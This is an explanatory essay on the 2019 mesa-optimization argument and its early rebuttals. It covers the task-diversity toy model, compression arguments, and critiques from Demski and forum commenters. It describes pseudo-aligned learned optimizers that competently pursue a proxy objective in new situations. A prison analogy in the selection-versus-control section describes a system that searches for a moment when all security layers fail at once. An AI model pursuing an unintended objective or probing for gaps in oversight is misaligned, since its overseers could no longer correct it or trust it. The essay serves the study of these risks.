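# Does training favor learned search? The 2019 compression argument and its early rebuttals

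## Search, heuristics and what training selects

Learned search is a computation inside a trained neural network that compares candidate actions or plans by some criterion and picks a good one. Chess programs have long searched through possible moves in this way, using procedures that programmers wrote by hand. The people who build a neural network instead choose an architecture and a measure of error, and an automatic training process finds the numbers that make the network perform well. AI safety researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether that process tends to produce networks that search.

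In the 2019 paper "Risks from Learned Optimization", Evan Hubinger and four coauthors argued that training may well favor search, partly because search copes better than fixed rules when situations vary widely, and partly because a search procedure can be much shorter to describe than the complicated behavior it produces. Critics replied that learned rules can handle the same tasks, that training may not favor short descriptions, and that search uses computation every time the network runs.

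The argument appeared in two forms at almost the same time. One was evhub's *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), a series of five posts dated 31 May and published under Hubinger's username on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. The other was a paper, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues' *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that supported the research, announced both on 7 June in *New paper* (2019), noting that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano had raised similar concerns before.

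Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues ask when a trained network will itself carry out optimization, and how what it optimizes for will compare with what its designers trained it to do. Their answers are theoretical. In the second forum post, they explain that they deliberately left out concrete examples. They expected the phenomenon mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, so producing it then would have required an artificial setup. Researchers could also see little of what happened inside a network and had no precise general definition of an optimizer, which made it hard to tell whether a given network was one. The 2019 argument about what training should favor therefore depends on its assumptions about training.

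### How training picks one network out of many

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training starts them at random values, runs the network on examples, and measures its error with a loss function. It then calculates which direction to change each parameter to lower the loss, moves every parameter a small step that way, and repeats. This method is called gradient descent. Hubinger and colleagues call the procedure that selects the parameters the base optimizer, and its criterion the base objective.

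The training data rarely determine a unique solution. Suppose a tiny network has to score objects in a maze, 1 for a door and 0 for anything else. Its inputs are whether the object is a door (*d*) and whether it is red (*r*), each 0 or 1, and its output is *w*₁*d* + *w*₂*r*. In the training mazes every door is red and nothing else is, so only the sum of the two weights matters. Any pair with *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1 fits perfectly, including (1, 0), which detects doors, and (0, 1), which detects redness.

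The loss on a red door is (*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 1)², which has the same slope in both weights, so gradient descent changes them by equal amounts. Weights that start at (0, 0) stop at (0.5, 0.5), and weights that start at (0.6, 0) stop at (0.8, 0.2). The two networks agree on everything in training, but the first scores a blue door and a red curtain equally, while the second scores the door far higher.

An inductive bias is the tendency of an architecture and its training process to select some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. In the toy case, the bias came from the starting point and the step rule. In a real network, it also comes from the wiring, the penalties on large weights, and the network's size. Hubinger and colleagues describe two extremes. A model that learns the correct output for every input independently, like a lookup table, will never search. A hypothetical training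 process that returned the shortest program able to solve the task might plausibly return one that does. Gradient descent on real networks lies somewhere between, and they acknowledged that it was less clear whether it favors search.

A solution must also be reachable by training. Gradient descent moves downhill in small steps, so it can miss an excellent network if poor ones surround it. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) describes this as a particular difficulty for search, since a large part of a search algorithm may have to be in place before any of it improves performance.

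In a 2021 interview, Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, asked Hubinger why researchers should look inside the network at all. Filan pointed out that gradient descent selects mostly on behavior and that researchers could say very little about internals, so it might be easier to predict behavior alone. Hubinger replied that behavior in training doesn't fully determine what happens afterwards. He gave the example of a network trained on small mazes with a green arrow at the end of each. In larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle, it may get lost, go to the end, or go to the arrow. A network that goes to the end and one that goes to the arrow behave identically in training, so only inductive biases determine which one training produces. A claim that training favors search is therefore a claim about inductive bias, which researchers in 2019 understood much less well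 than behavior.

### Three ways through a maze

The alternatives to search are easy to see in a network that has to produce a route from a maze's entrance to its exit.

It might store a list of turns, such as left, left, right, straight on. This is a memorized policy, one that stores the right output for each input separately. It needs almost no computation at run time, but the list grows with the length of the route, and moving one wall can make it useless.

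The network might instead have learned a heuristic, a rule that maps situations to actions without comparing alternatives at run time. One example is "keep your right hand on the wall", which the network can apply at each junction using only what is in front of it. This rule works in any maze whose walls all connect to the outer boundary, though it may take a long route. In a maze with free-standing blocks of wall, the network can go in circles forever.

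The network might instead search. One simple procedure marks every cell one step from the entrance, then every unmarked cell one step from those, and continues until it marks the exit. It then traces the marks back to get the route. This finds a shortest path in any maze that has one, but it requires a map of the maze and memory for the marks. The network also has to repeat the search for each new maze, and larger mazes take more work.

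All three kinds of network produce the same moves on a maze whose right-hand wall leads straight to the exit, so someone who watched only that maze could not tell them apart.

Hubinger and colleagues noted that simple heuristics are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so training need not produce search there. They also conceded that many networks of the time used vastly more computation in training than in running the finished network. For those networks, it seemed better to do most of the optimization during training and produce highly tuned heuristics. Their argument for search applied to tasks where they thought this approach stops working.

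### What the 2019 paper counts as an optimizer

The paper deliberately defines an optimizer narrowly. A system qualifies only if it is "internally searching through a search space" of outputs, policies, plans or similar things for those that score high on an objective function that it explicitly represents.

Good results alone do not make a system an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but nothing in the cap searches for ways to do it; the human designer did the searching. The example comes from Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, which gives much of the credit for it to Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, and it is part of why the 2019 paper defines optimizers by their internals. Similarly, training optimizes an ordinary image classifier for low error, but the classifier generally performs no optimization of its own.

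A mesa-optimizer is a learned model that is itself an optimizer in this sense. *Mesa* is meant as the opposite of *meta*, since a meta-optimizer tunes the training process from one level above, while a mesa-optimizer is a product of training, one level below. The word refers to the whole network, viewed as an algorithm, and *Risks from Learned Optimization* warns against picturing a little agent that has formed inside it. The paper illustrates the kind of computation it means with TreeQN, a game-playing network whose designers built a tree search into its layers, and suggests that a sufficiently flexible network could learn something similar without anyone building it in.

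### Why the objective matters

A network that searches must score its candidates by some criterion, which *Risks from Learned Optimization* calls the mesa-objective. Programmers specify the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever criterion training found that gave good performance.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent that is rewarded for reaching a door and sees only red doors in training. The objectives "reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn identical reward. In mazes with blue doors and scattered red objects, an agent with the second objective will go to the red objects. The paper calls such a network pseudo-aligned, meaning that its objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not robustly beyond it. It calls the problem of closing the gap between the two objectives the inner alignment problem, as distinct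 from the older problem of choosing a base objective that matches what people want.

The gap worried them more in a network that searches because search keeps working in unfamiliar places. In a new maze, a searching network may skillfully reach the wrong goal, while a set of heuristics may just wander. They also feared that a network nobody meant to be an optimizer might start to optimize powerfully and take extreme actions outside its intended role.

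*Risks from Learned Optimization* uses evolution as an analogy. Evolution selects organisms for reproductive fitness, and most of them, such as plants, follow heuristics that evolution has tuned. Humans also plan, and they do so in pursuit of their own goals, so a person may decide to have no children. The authors offered the analogy as an illustration and, to some extent, an existence proof, but did not expect it to hold up under close scrutiny.

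This worry depends less on search than the definition suggests. In a footnote to the first forum post of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues say that they are worried about optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that. A forum post from later that year, *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019), gives an example where search is not necessary. A small network is trained in a maze game where keys open chests and the reward comes from the chests. "Go to the nearest key" is a good proxy for reward, and a plain network can follow it by walking along walls until a key comes into view. The network collects keys even when they are useless, and it does so without comparing plans. One of the 2019 co-authors replied in the comments that talk of mesa-optimization was too specific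 for the practical worry, and that the paper might have benefited from a broader view.

So a network without search can still pursue the wrong thing. Search would change how competently it does so in new situations, and whether researchers could hope to find and read an explicit objective inside it.

### Selection and control

Demski thought the problem was the word "optimizer" itself. *Selection vs Control* (2019), a direct response to the forum sequence, divides the term into selection and control.

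An algorithm such as simulated annealing performs selection. It constructs a candidate, gets feedback on its quality, tries another, and eventually outputs one. It can try any candidate, a bad early try does not spoil a later one, and only the final output matters. A heat-seeking missile instead performs control, reading its sensors and adjusting its fins as it flies a single path. Every adjustment matters, and the other paths it could have flown are only hypothetical.

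In the maze, the procedure that marks cells is selection and the wall rule is control. One often contains the other. A chess program is a controller because each move it plays is final, but it chooses the move by examining many candidates, which is selection. Demski remarks that the best way people know to build very powerful controllers is to put a search inside them.

The 2019 definition covers only selection, and Demski doubted that this was the right place to draw the line. A guided missile may track its target with a simple model of the world and compute its steering from a formula. Such a missile would still have no objective in the paper's sense, because it never compares options. The definition also excludes plants, which Demski likens to very complex thermostats, even though they achieve complicated things in complicated environments.

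The distinction between selection and control is also a matter of degree. If evaluating an option takes no resources, a system can check them all and output the best. As evaluation takes more resources, the system has to choose more carefully which few to try. When evaluation takes too many, the system must commit to a single option without evaluating it first, which is pure control. Demski had no formal version of the distinction, and came to suspect that it separates two ways of analyzing a system more than two kinds of system.

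People are an awkward case for the strict definition, though the paper treats them as the prime example of mesa-optimizers. In the comments on *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, its author guessed that a brain usually weighs at most three or four alternatives per action, after heuristics have done most of the deciding. On that view humans barely search, and neither would a network that generated a handful of options by habit and compared them. Many arguments about whether networks search at all depend on whether this kind of limited comparison counts.

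Another commenter thought a little search was enough to matter, and gave the example of a prison with five layers of security, each 90% reliable. A prisoner who would leave only if the doors happened to be open stays inside with 99.999% certainty. A second prisoner behaves the same way except for one hour a day spent working on an escape. The 99.999% figure doesn't apply to the second prisoner, who is looking for a moment when all five layers fail together.

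## The case from task diversity

Hubinger and colleagues' first argument for learned search starts from the fact that few of the possible policies are good, so most must be ruled out before a network can perform well. Training can do this in advance and produce a network with ready-made heuristics, or the trained network can do some of it at run time by searching. They argue that doing it at run time becomes the better option as the network faces more varied situations.

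### Counting selection in bits

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) defines the unit used in this argument. It starts with the fraction of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. The optimization power, in bits, is the number of times the whole space must be halved to reach that fraction. A one-in-1,024 outcome takes 10 bits, and a one-in-a-million outcome takes about 20.

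In a maze with 20 junctions, where the route turns left or right at each and only one list of turns leads out, there are 2²⁰ possible lists, a little over a million. Picking the right one therefore takes 20 bits. A process that applies only 15 bits is left with 32 lists it can't tell apart, 31 of which fail. Hubinger and colleagues generalize from this kind of case, arguing that guaranteeing any given level of performance takes some minimum number of bits, wherever they come from.

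Training could supply all 20 bits and store the finished list in the network. Or it could produce a network that finds its own way out, applying 20 bits in every maze. Yudkowsky drew a similar contrast between the programmers of Deep Blue, who optimized the chess computer once, and Deep Blue itself, which had to optimize each game separately.

Storing the route through a single maze takes little training. Storing the routes for a thousand mazes takes 20,000 bits of training if the routes are unrelated, while a searching network still needs only 20 bits in whichever maze it is in. In a maze that training never included, the searching network can start at once, while training can correct a network of stored routes only afterwards. The paper calls an environment diverse in this sense, when working out good policies for every case in advance takes an enormous amount of computation and working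 one out for a known case takes far less.

### The toy model

The paper turns this into a formula with four quantities.

- *N* is the number of different instances of the task, each of which needs a completely distinct policy.
- *P* is the optimization power, in bits, that training applies in total. The authors take it to be roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- *x* is the optimization power that the network itself applies in each instance at run time.
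- *f*(*x*) is the part of *P* that training must use up to produce a network capable of *x* bits of search.

After paying for the search, training has *P* − *f*(*x*) bits left for tuning the network's heuristics. Tuning for one instance doesn't help with any other, so each instance gets only an *N*th of it. The run-time bits need no such division, because the network can direct all of them at the instance in front of it. Each instance therefore receives (*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x* bits. The authors assume that training arrives at the value of *x* that makes this total largest:

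*x*\* = arg max [ (*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x* ]

"Risks from Learned Optimization" leaves *f* unspecified. Suppose that *f*(*x*) = *x*², so that each extra bit of search is harder to obtain than the one before, and that *P* is 10,000.

| Instances (*N*) | Best amount of search (*x*\*) | Training bits used on search | Tuning bits per instance | Total per instance | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
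| 10 | 5 | 25 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 2,500 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 10,000 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

With ten instances, search adds 0.25%, so a network of pure heuristics would do almost as well. With a hundred, search supplies 40% of the total. With two hundred, the best use of training is to put everything into search and tune no heuristics.

Adding one bit of search uses up about *f*′(*x*) bits of training, where *f*′ is the slope of *f*. Those bits would otherwise have given each of the *N* instances *f*′(*x*)/*N* bits of tuning, while the extra search gives each instance a full bit. More search therefore helps as long as *f*′(*x*) is below *N*, and the best amount is where *f*′(*x*) = *N*. For *f*(*x*) = *x*², the slope is 2*x*, so *x*\* = *N*/2. More instances make each bit of search more valuable because the training bits are used only once and every instance benefits.

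Training can't use more than *P* bits, so the network in the example stays at 100 bits of search for any *N* above 200. A network without search would have only 10 bits per instance at *N* = 1,000. The paper also notes that a network's limited computation at run time caps *x*, however much training is available.

The condition *f*′(*x*) = *N* does not include *P*, so the best amount of search for a hundred instances is still 50 bits if training applies a million bits instead of 10,000. Tuning then contributes 9,975 bits per instance, for a total of 10,025, compared with 10,000 for heuristics alone. Search would still improve the network, but by too little to be considered the basis of its performance. The model therefore gives search a large role only where training is weak relative to the variety of its tasks. Pure heuristics cannot solve a task that requires 120 bits per instance at *P*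 = 10,000, but they can at *P* = 20,000.

### What the formula takes for granted

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable simplifying assumptions. The division by *N* comes entirely from the assumption that every instance needs its own policy. If one wall-following rule solved all *N* mazes, training could tune that rule once and every maze would get the full benefit. Real tasks may well share much of their policy.

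*N* is hard to quantify. A footnote in the paper compares two environments. One has fixed broad features and random details, while the other contains two very different kinds of instance, with no variation within each kind. It isn't clear which has the larger *N*. The paper suggests holding diversity constant at every level but one and asking what happens as diversity at that level varies. This makes the direction of the effect meaningful, but it gives no way to calculate *N* for a real training set.

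The formula also adds the bits from training to the bits from run-time search, which is correct only if the search starts with the options that the trained heuristics have left. Suppose a network has four possible moves, one of them good. If training rules out two moves, it supplies one bit, and comparing the remaining two at run time supplies the second bit needed to pick one move in four. If the network instead compares all four moves at run time, the search supplies both bits and the bit from training adds nothing.

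Run-time bits also count in full only if the network evaluates its options correctly. A commenter on the forum version of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) objected that search generalizes well only when a system can accurately identify its options, their consequences and how good those consequences are. For example, a network that is wrong about which walls are solid may plan a route through one.

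Finally, the arg max assumes that training can reach the best division between tuning and search. Suppose that, because a search procedure is hard to build in small steps, the first bit of search takes a fixed 2,500 bits of training on top of the *x*². Search then raises the total only when there are more than 100 instances. Even above that number, gradient descent might never get through the 2,500 bits, because half a search procedure brings no improvement. Training could therefore still produce heuristics even when *P* and *N* are large enough to favor search.

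### Does search cost the same everywhere?

The formula writes the resources search requires as *f*(*x*), which does not depend on *N*. A more diverse environment therefore makes search more valuable without increasing the resources it requires. In a footnote, the paper justifies leaving out *N* on the ground that optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same in any environment.

One commenter called this "blatantly false" unless only agents like AIXI count as optimizers, a definition that would exclude humans. AIXI is a theoretical agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, which no real computer could do. The commenter pointed out that training will usually have narrowed the possibilities already, so a search that ignores this repeats work. To avoid that, training has to build this environment-specific knowledge into the search.

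The commenter's examples came from computer science, where structured problems are often far easier than general ones. One is the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether a set of variables can be given true and false values that meet a list of conditions. If every condition involves at most two variables, as in "*A* or not *B*", a program can solve it quickly. When one part of a condition fails, the other must hold, so the program follows these implications and checks whether any variable would have to be false if true and true if false. With three variables in a condition, nobody knows a method that is fast on every case. Another example is finding the longest route through a network of one-way roads, which is hard when the roads can loop back but easy when they never do. Without loops, a program can take the towns in the order the roads run and record the longest route to each.

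A solver that exploits structure in its environment reaches the best answer with little computation, but it is useless where that structure is missing. So the training needed to obtain an *x*-bit optimizer depends on the environment in which it has to provide those *x* bits of optimization.

Hubinger replied that the cost would definitely vary with the environment, and that the question was how much. He expected environments to differ mainly in how much optimization they need, and less in how hard it is to obtain a given amount. The footnote had said that the cost should be independent of the environment. The authors changed this to "relatively independent" and added that the independence would not be complete. The commenter had the opposite intuition "quite strongly" but did not pursue it, and nobody in the exchange measured *f* on any task.

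How much depends on this becomes clear from the extreme case. Suppose that each instance has a structure of its own, and that training has to build each one into the search separately. The cost is then proportional to *N*, and one can write it as *N* × *g*(*x*), where *g* is the cost per instance. The total for each instance becomes

(*P* − *N* *g*(*x*))/*N* + *x* = *P*/*N* − *g*(*x*) + *x*

*N* now appears only in *P*/*N*, which doesn't depend on *x*, so the best amount of search satisfies *g*′(*x*) = 1 whether there are ten instances or two hundred. With *g*(*x*) = *x*²/100, which matches the earlier trade-off at a hundred instances, the best amount is 50 bits for up to 400 instances, and it adds 25 bits to the total. Beyond 400, training no longer supplies enough bits to trade for 50 bits of search, and the best amount of search falls as diversity grows. If instead each bit of search uses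 up two bits of training per instance, search lowers the total however diverse the tasks are.

In the *x*²/100 example, search would still make up a growing share of the total, from 50 of 1,025 bits at ten instances to 50 of 75 at two hundred, because the amount of tuning falls. But the argument was meant to show that diversity leads training to produce a stronger search, and that would no longer follow.

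Hubinger's weaker claim lies between these cases. If the cost of search grows with the square root of *N*, so that *f* is √*N* × *x*², the best amount is √*N*/2. This still rises with diversity, but at a hundred instances it is 5 bits instead of 50. A cost that is only "relatively independent" of diversity therefore preserves the direction of the result, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how fast the cost grows with *N*.

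### How many bits does gradient descent apply?

Another commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* was puzzled by the unit itself, and asked how many times gradient descent halves the search space. The best answer in the thread was to take the loss that training reached, find what share of all parameter settings does at least as well, and count the halvings needed to get down to that share. If *L* is the loss reached, the number of bits is

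−log₂ ( size of the set of settings with loss ≤ *L* / size of the set of all settings )

The person who suggested this admitted that one shouldn't really measure the sizes of such spaces. The problem appears even in the two-weight network that scores doors and red objects, whose loss is (*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 1)². Suppose training brings the loss down to 0.01. Any pair of weights that sums to between 0.9 and 1.1 does at least this well. If each weight can lie between 0 and 1, 19% of all pairs qualify, and training has applied 2.4 bits. If each weight can lie between −10 and 10, fewer than 1% qualify, and the same training has applied 6.7 bits. With no limit on the weights, the figure is infinite. Weighting each setting by its probability as a random starting point avoids the infinity, but the answer then depends on which starting distribution the programmers chose.

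The measure also fits badly with the assumption that *P* is proportional to the number of training steps. If the network reaches a loss of 0.01 after a hundred steps and stays there for nine hundred more, the later steps add no bits. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* described a related confusion between power, which one can observe from the result alone, and effort, which depends on the search process and the resources each step uses. The toy model uses *P* sometimes for power and sometimes for effort.

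Adding *P* and *x* is also problematic because the thread's formula counts parameter settings, while the network's run-time search selects among actions or plans. Many parameter settings produce the same behavior, so a bit in one space need not equal a bit in the other.

More bits also don't always mean a better result. *How to measure optimisation power*, a forum post on Yudkowsky's measure, objects that it counts how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. An AI could find a solution that is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. The toy model assumes that training maximizes bits as a stand-in for maximizing performance, but a large gain in bits may bring only a small gain in performance.

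Yudkowsky accepted that nobody can calculate exact optimization powers for the vast majority of real problems, and offered the measure as an ideal to compare practical methods against. The measure can serve a similar purpose in the toy model. The model's terms show why optimization that training does once could beat optimization it does for every instance, but nobody can calculate how much search to expect by plugging in a real network's *P*, *N* and *f*.

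### Plants, animals and people

The paper returns to its evolution analogy to illustrate the effect of diversity. Evolution has to spread its optimization power over a very wide range of conditions, so it can give plants only simple responses. Animals with nervous systems can use information about their situation to do some optimization of their own, which allows much more complex behavior. Humans do so much of this that they find good policies in environments their ancestors never encountered. In the paper's model, the natural world has a very large *N*, and brains are a way of supplying *x*.

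The analogy to human evolution is weaker evidence about gradient descent than about selection in general, because another evolutionary pressure favored brains that work things out for themselves. Evolution selects DNA, which specifies the brain only indirectly, while gradient descent sets every parameter directly. Hubinger and colleagues call the indirect route an information funnel, say that it creates pressure to compress the brain's structure, and acknowledge that deep learning has nothing like it. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), a forum post that argues against the compression case for search, lists this difference among its caveats about the human example. Modern networks have far more parameters than they need, so they face no comparable pressure. Human planning may therefore have come from the funnel rather than from the diversity of tasks on the savanna.

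The post's author also doubted, in the comments, that search explains why humans do better than other species. The author found it more plausible that language and imitation let people accumulate knowledge and coordinate on a huge scale, and that individuals are not especially good at optimizing. A commenter replied that search can still be important to what people do even if culture matters too. That seems right, but it weakens the paper's illustration, because the difference between humans and other animals may come largely from stored solutions that pass between people, which are closer to heuristics than to search.

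In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah, an AI safety researcher, gives a version of the evolutionary argument that rests more on the weakness of training than on the diversity of tasks. He thought gradient descent was too simple and inefficient to do sophisticated learning by itself, so training would have to produce a mesa-optimizer, much as evolution produced humans who learn. He doubted that babies are born with much built in, and said he would expect artificial general intelligence to take longer if evolution turned out to have put a great deal into humans directly. That discovery would also weaken the example as evidence for learned search, since evolution would have contributed more directly to human abilities than the comparison assumes.

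### Keeping tasks narrow

If task diversity favors search, designers can discourage search by reducing diversity. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training many separate AI services on restricted tasks, which together could offer everything a single general-purpose system does. They think this might remain competitive with other approaches.

The toy model supports the first half of the suggestion and gives some reason to doubt the second. With 200 instances, *P* = 10,000 and *f*(*x*) = *x*², the general network does best with 100 bits of search and no tuned heuristics. If its work is divided among 20 services with 10 instances each, the best amount of search in each falls to 5 bits. But if the services share the original training budget, each gets 500 bits and reaches only 52.5 bits per instance, against 100 for the general network. Matching the general network would take 975 bits of training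 per service, or 19,500 altogether, nearly twice the budget. The general network learns search once and uses it in all 200 instances, while each service has to rely mostly on tuned heuristics. A developer who wanted to reach a given performance with the least training would choose the general network, which uses more search.

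## The case from compression

Hubinger and colleagues' second argument for learned search is about the size of the algorithm that training produces. Size here means description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that specifies the algorithm.

### The premises

As Hubinger and colleagues present it, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some tasks require a very complex policy.
2. Training generally favors less complex algorithms over more complex ones that perform equally well.
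3. A search procedure is a compressed form of the policy it produces.
4. So on those tasks, all else being equal, training has an incentive to produce a search procedure.

The argument must use "complex" in more than one sense. A policy produced by a short search procedure has a short description, namely the procedure itself, so it is complex only in the sense that it is long when written out case by case. The argument therefore applies to policies that look complicated but have a short description.

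Search saves space in two ways. Training has to encode only how to find a policy, not the policy's details. It can also encode much less about the environment, because a network that reads a maze's map at run time doesn't need to store where the walls are.

On AXRP (2021), Hubinger compared this to a choice programmers make. A program that keeps calling a slow function with the same inputs can store the results in a table, which makes the program faster but larger. A searching network is like the small, slow version, and a memorized policy is like the large, fast one. Filan asked whether training that favored fast networks might produce a table of everything a dangerous optimizer would do, which would presumably be just as bad. Hubinger thought this very unlikely. In a diverse environment the table would take up too much space, and it would also need the optimizer's answers for situations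 that training never included. If so, a network that behaves like a competent planner in unfamiliar situations probably contains something much shorter than a table, though not necessarily a search.

### Storing routes or solving mazes

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the argument with a network that has to output a path through a maze. They give no numbers, but suppose the route passes 300 junctions and turns left or right at each. Storing the route takes at most 300 bits, one per junction. A route with a pattern, such as "always left", takes fewer, but few routes have one. There are 2³⁰⁰ possible routes and fewer than 2²⁹¹ programs of 290 bits or less, so fewer than 1 route in 512 can be produced by a program that saves ten bits or more.

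Suppose a program that can solve any maze takes *S* bits. For one maze, the solver is shorter than the stored route only if *S* is less than 300. For *M* mazes with unrelated routes, the solver still takes *S* bits but the stored routes take up to 300*M*, so the solver is shorter once *M* is greater than *S*/300. A network that stores routes also needs slightly more bits to recognize which maze it is in.

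The solver that marks cells outward from the entrance fits in about 160 characters of Python, or roughly 1,300 bits at eight bits per character. Storing the routes takes fewer bits than the solver for up to four mazes (1,200 bits) and more from five mazes on (1,500 bits). For a thousand mazes, the stored routes take 300,000 bits, about 230 times as many as the solver.

Hubinger and colleagues go further and suggest that training on a single maze might produce a network that can solve all mazes, if the maze is long and complicated enough and the pressure toward short descriptions is strong enough. For a solver that takes 1,300 bits to describe, the maze would need more than 1,300 junctions. This undercuts their suggestion of keeping tasks narrow to discourage search, because a service trained on one long, intricate task could still end up with a general solver.

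The exact threshold depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for finding shortest paths, the solver might take 20 characters, or 160 bits, which is shorter than the stored route for a single maze of 300 junctions. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the report *Scheming AIs*, notes that people often ignore such differences because changing the language adds only a constant to every description length, but he is unsure when that constant matters. In the maze example, it determines whether the solver is shorter than the stored route for one maze, but makes almost no difference for a thousand mazes. A neural network's "language" is its own architecture, which has no ready-made command for finding paths.

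The solver may also need information specific to each maze. In the last section, a commenter objected that a useful optimizer has to carry knowledge of its environment. Suppose each maze requires *k* extra bits, perhaps a hint about which regions are dead ends, so that the search finishes in time. The solver is then shorter when

*S* + *kM* < 300*M*, or *M* > *S*/(300 − *k*)

With *S* = 1,300 and *k* = 100, the solver becomes shorter at seven mazes instead of five. With *k* = 290 it takes 131 mazes, and with *k* = 300 the solver never becomes shorter. The objection weakens this argument less than it weakened the toy model of task diversity, where a term proportional to the number of instances stopped diversity from increasing the amount of search at all. For the mazes, such a term only delays the point at which search becomes the shorter option, unless the hints are as long as the routes.

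### Chess and random labels

Hubinger and colleagues expect the strongest effect in tasks whose details vary widely but whose high-level features stay the same. Chess is one of their examples. It has more than 10⁴⁰ legal positions, so no network could store a move for each. But a single strategy works well in all of them, which is searching a tree of possible moves and using learned heuristics to choose which branches to explore. The same strategy works for Go and shogi. Programmers wrote the tree search in the best programs of 2019 by hand, so those programs show that a compact solution exists, but not that training would find it.

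Hubinger and colleagues think that a classifier trained on random noise is unlikely to benefit from compression. Suppose someone labels 10,000 pictures "cat" or "dog" by flipping a coin. The labels contain 10,000 bits, and almost certainly no program much shorter than that can reproduce them. Search can't help, because a network that searches needs a criterion that ranks the right answer above the wrong one. For coin flips, the only such criterion is the list of labels. In a maze, the criterion is "this path reaches the exit", which is short and easy to check. Search therefore compresses a policy only when recognizing good answers takes far fewer bits than storing them.

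Ordinary photographs fall between these cases. Pictures of cats differ in many details but share features such as ears and fur, so a classifier can use general rules that are much shorter than a list of labels. The task has the mixture of varied details and common features that Hubinger and colleagues describe, yet the rules can classify a picture without comparing alternatives.

### Where a preference for short algorithms could come from

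Hubinger and colleagues expect almost every training process to have some bias toward simplicity, and they name several sources.

Developers can add an explicit penalty to the loss, commonly a small multiple of the sum of the squared weights, so that training favors small weights. Of the two-weight networks that score red doors perfectly, the door detector (1, 0) has a sum of squares of 1, and the mixed network (0.5, 0.5) has 0.5. The penalty therefore favors the mixed network, although "is it a door?" is the shorter rule. Developers can also constrain the architecture, for example by reusing weights or removing connections, which leaves fewer independent numbers to set in training.

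The architecture may also favor simple functions, even without a penalty on complexity. The 2019 paper cites Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis, who found that neural networks are more likely to fit a simple function to their training data than a complicated one.

In the forum version, Hubinger and colleagues list limited capacity as another source of pressure toward simplicity. Suppose a network can hold 100,000 bits, enough to store the routes through 333 mazes. If training includes a thousand mazes, the network can perform well on all of them only by replacing stored routes with something shorter. A 1,300-bit solver would handle every maze and leave 98,700 bits for other tasks. Carlsmith finds a similar explanation the most compelling reason to expect simplicity to matter: an algorithm that uses fewer parameters frees the others for work that earns more reward. This explanation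 doesn't require training to prefer simplicity for its own sake, but it does require space to be scarce, so the pressure weakens in a network with far more parameters than its task needs.

Hubinger gave another reason on AXRP, based on double descent. As a network trains, its error on new examples may fall, rise as it overfits its training data, and then fall again if training continues after it fits every example. Hubinger interpreted this to mean that stopping at the first perfect fit gives whichever solution training reached first, while further training selects among the many solutions that fit and moves toward the simplest. If so, more training would make search more likely.

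The compression and diversity arguments disagree about what happens when developers train the same network on the same tasks for longer. In the diversity argument's toy model, once training can supply the best amount of search, further training goes into heuristics and search becomes a smaller share of the total. Hubinger added that developers generally don't train far past the point of fitting the data, and that stopping very early introduces different biases.

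### The information funnel

Evolution faces a much tighter limit on description length than gradient descent does. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, each one of four letters, so it holds around six billion bits. The brain has about 100 trillion connections. Even if each connection needed only one bit and the genome encoded nothing else, it could specify fewer than one connection in 10,000. The genome therefore can't specify a human policy connection by connection. Evolution has to select short instructions for growing a brain, which then gets most of its detail from experience.

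Under that limit, a general ability to work out what to do has an advantage over a separate instinct for every situation because it takes up less of the genome. Gradient descent has no such limit, so it can fill a network with separate rules if those rules reduce the loss.

Hubinger and colleagues thought that a funnel might appear if a training process designed architectures instead of setting weights, since it would have to learn a single policy for creating architectures that could solve all of its problems. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* suggested that limited bandwidth could also act as the bottleneck if developers train a network across many computers with slow connections between them.

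### Ruling out a bundle of rules

In 2022 the AI safety researcher John Wentworth put the argument much more strongly in a discussion of what an AI would come to value if its developers rewarded it for making people smile. One suggestion was that it would acquire many separate rules for particular situations, such as telling a joke when a person is nearby, each of which steers it toward something that earned reward in the past. Wentworth thought that one could "probably rule out" this outcome because, as quoted in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, such a collection of rules is "a much less compact policy-encoding than an explicit search process" with simple objectives. Hubinger and colleagues had claimed only an incentive toward compressed policies, all else being equal.

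In *What's General-Purpose Search*, johnswentworth (2022) argued that training should favor compact algorithms because more settings of a network's parameters implement them. If an algorithm needs fewer parameters, the others can take any value without affecting it, so training is more likely to come across a setting that implements it.

The five mazes show how strong this effect could be. Suppose a network has 2,000 bits of parameters, and that each bit of an algorithm's description fixes one of them. The 1,300-bit solver leaves 700 bits free, so 2⁷⁰⁰ settings implement it. The 1,500 bits of stored routes leave 500 free, so 2⁵⁰⁰ settings implement them. The solver is only 13% shorter, but it has 2²⁰⁰ times as many settings. A random choice among the settings that solve all five mazes would almost never be one that stores the routes.

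If training worked like that random draw, Wentworth's confidence would be justified wherever search is the shorter option. But gradient descent moves in small steps, which may make a bundle of rules easier to reach than a solver, because each rule can help as soon as training adds it. The calculation also assumes that a bit of program length corresponds to a bit of parameters, which might hold roughly or not at all.

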